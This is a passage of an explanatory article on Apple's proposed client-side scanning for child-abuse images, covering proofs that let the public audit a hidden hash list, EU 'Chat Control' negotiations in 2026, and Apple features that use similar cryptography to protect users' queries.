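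Few critics found fault with the cryptographic proofs. In *Analyzing Cryptography in Context*, Canetti, Ha and Kaptchuk use Apple's proposal to examine a gap in such proofs. Cryptographers normally don't have to state what social properties a system should have once people use it, so a protocol can meet a formal definition that leaves out what the critics fear most.

### Proving something about a list without showing it

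Kulshrestha and Mayer later worked with Sarah Scheffler on ways for the public to check a hidden list. Their *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (2023) offers three kinds of proof. The software index ecosyste.ms describes their code as accountability mechanisms for Apple's system.

With the first kind, outside organisations that can lawfully examine abuse images check the list's entries and sign the blinded version. Anyone can verify the signatures without learning the hashes. To secretly add an entry, the server would have to deceive these organisations or get them to cooperate.

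The second kind shows that a particular lawful picture is not on the list. In the toy example, suppose people worry that the list contains a famous protest photograph whose hash becomes 6. Apple could publish 6³, which leaves 9, with a zero-knowledge proof that it used the same power that turned 2 into 8, without revealing that power. The photograph's place on the list contains 12, not 9, so everyone can see that the photograph isn't there. The server can't offer this proof for every picture people submit, because a refusal would reveal that a picture is on the list.

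The third kind concerns mistakes. It guarantees that users whose content the system wrongly flagged will eventually find out.

Scheffler and her colleagues say technology alone can't settle whether people should trust the list. A signature shows that a group approved an entry, but the group may have made a mistake or given in to a government. A proof about one protest photograph doesn't cover the thousands of others that nobody asked about.

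The proofs also do not cover the hash network itself. In the attack by Jain and colleagues, the extra entry comes from a picture that looks illegal, so honest groups could sign it. The second kind of proof could expose the attack if somebody asked about a photo of the target whose hash matched the entry, but they would first have to suspect who the target was. To rule out a second purpose, auditors would need to check both the list and how the supplier trained the network.

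### What EU law allows

The European Union has argued since 2022 about how far services may scan private messages for child abuse. Opponents call the proposed regulation "Chat Control". The European Commission's original proposal included scanning encrypted messages. In practice, this would have required client-side scanning, in which software on the phone checks messages before they are encrypted.

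For now, a temporary EU regulation lets services scan voluntarily. An earlier version expired on 3 April 2026, and the current one, adopted in July, runs until 3 April 2028. On 9 July, 314 members of the European Parliament voted to reject the measure, but this fell short of the 360 votes needed, as Kosmo's *Datenschutz vs. Kinderschutz* explains. Parliament did exclude from the permission any content to which end-to-end encryption applies, has applied or will apply. The words "will apply" cover a message that the sender's phone has not yet encrypted, so a messaging service can't use this permission for a detector like Apple's in an end-to-end encrypted app.

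The permanent rules are still being negotiated, with a meeting due on 8 December 2026. In June, the negotiators provisionally agreed to leave encrypted content out. But *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports that a document leaked on 1 December contains a proposal from Ireland, which currently chairs the Council of member states, to drop the explicit protection for encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could allow client-side scanning.

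The two sides also disagree about what services may look for and whose messages they may search. At least nine governments want to let services search for known images, new images and adults' attempts to groom children. Parliament wants to allow searches only for known images, and only when they target particular suspects and a judge has approved them (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*).

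More than 600 scientists wrote to the EU institutions on 1 December in support of Parliament's position, according to TechRadar's *Chat Control*. They argue that perceptual hashes are easy to evade and can lead to false accusations, and that nobody can build a detector for new images or grooming with an error rate below a few percent. Jain and colleagues put the number of images sent daily on large encrypted platforms at 4.5 billion, so a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of them would flag 45 million a day. Dan Sexton, the IWF's technology chief, has dismissed such objections as misconceptions about how detection works. The IWF also says that searching only suspects' messages would be a mistake given the scale of the abuse.

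### The same cryptography, protecting the user

Similar cryptography already runs on phones, but mostly to hide the user's query from a company. Apple's *Combining Machine Learning and Homomorphic Encryption in the Apple Ecosystem* (2024) describes Enhanced Visual Search, which lets the Photos app recognise landmarks. The phone finds a part of a photo that might show a landmark, and a network on the phone turns it into a list of numbers. The phone encrypts these numbers with its own key and sends them to Apple. Apple's server compares the encrypted numbers with its landmarks by computing weighted sums, and only the phone can decrypt the resulting scores.

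To save work, the phone specifies which group of landmarks the server should search. This would reveal a little about the photo, so the phone also sends fake queries, and a relay hides the phone's network address from Apple. In late 2024, some users objected that Apple had turned the feature on without asking them. Encryption keeps Apple from seeing the photo, but it doesn't let users choose whether their phones send anything.

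Apple uses PIR for Live Caller ID Lookup, which fetches information about an unknown caller without revealing the caller's number to the service providing the information. Its Password Monitoring feature uses PSI to check whether a user's passwords have leaked, according to AppsFlyer's *Private set intersection*. Researchers have also tested PIR for finding which of a user's contacts use a messaging app. A prototype by Hetz and colleagues (2023) checked up to 1,024 contacts against more than two billion entries in less than two seconds on a phone.

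| System | Main secret | Hidden from | Who reads the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's 2021 plan | the list of images | the user | Apple, above the threshold |
| | photos that don't match | Apple | nobody |
| Enhanced Visual Search | part of the user's photo | Apple | the user |
| Live Caller ID Lookup | the caller's number | the lookup service | the user |
| Password Monitoring | the user's passwords | Apple | the user |
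| Contact search (Hetz and colleagues) | the user's contacts | the messaging service | the user |

Apple did release one child-protection detector, Communication Safety, which since December 2021 has looked for nudity in pictures that children receive or try to send. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* explains that when a child receives a flagged picture, the phone blurs it and warns the child. Because the child sees the result, they could test which pictures set the feature off. The criterion is public and doesn't need to be hidden, since the feature is meant to warn the person holding the phone.
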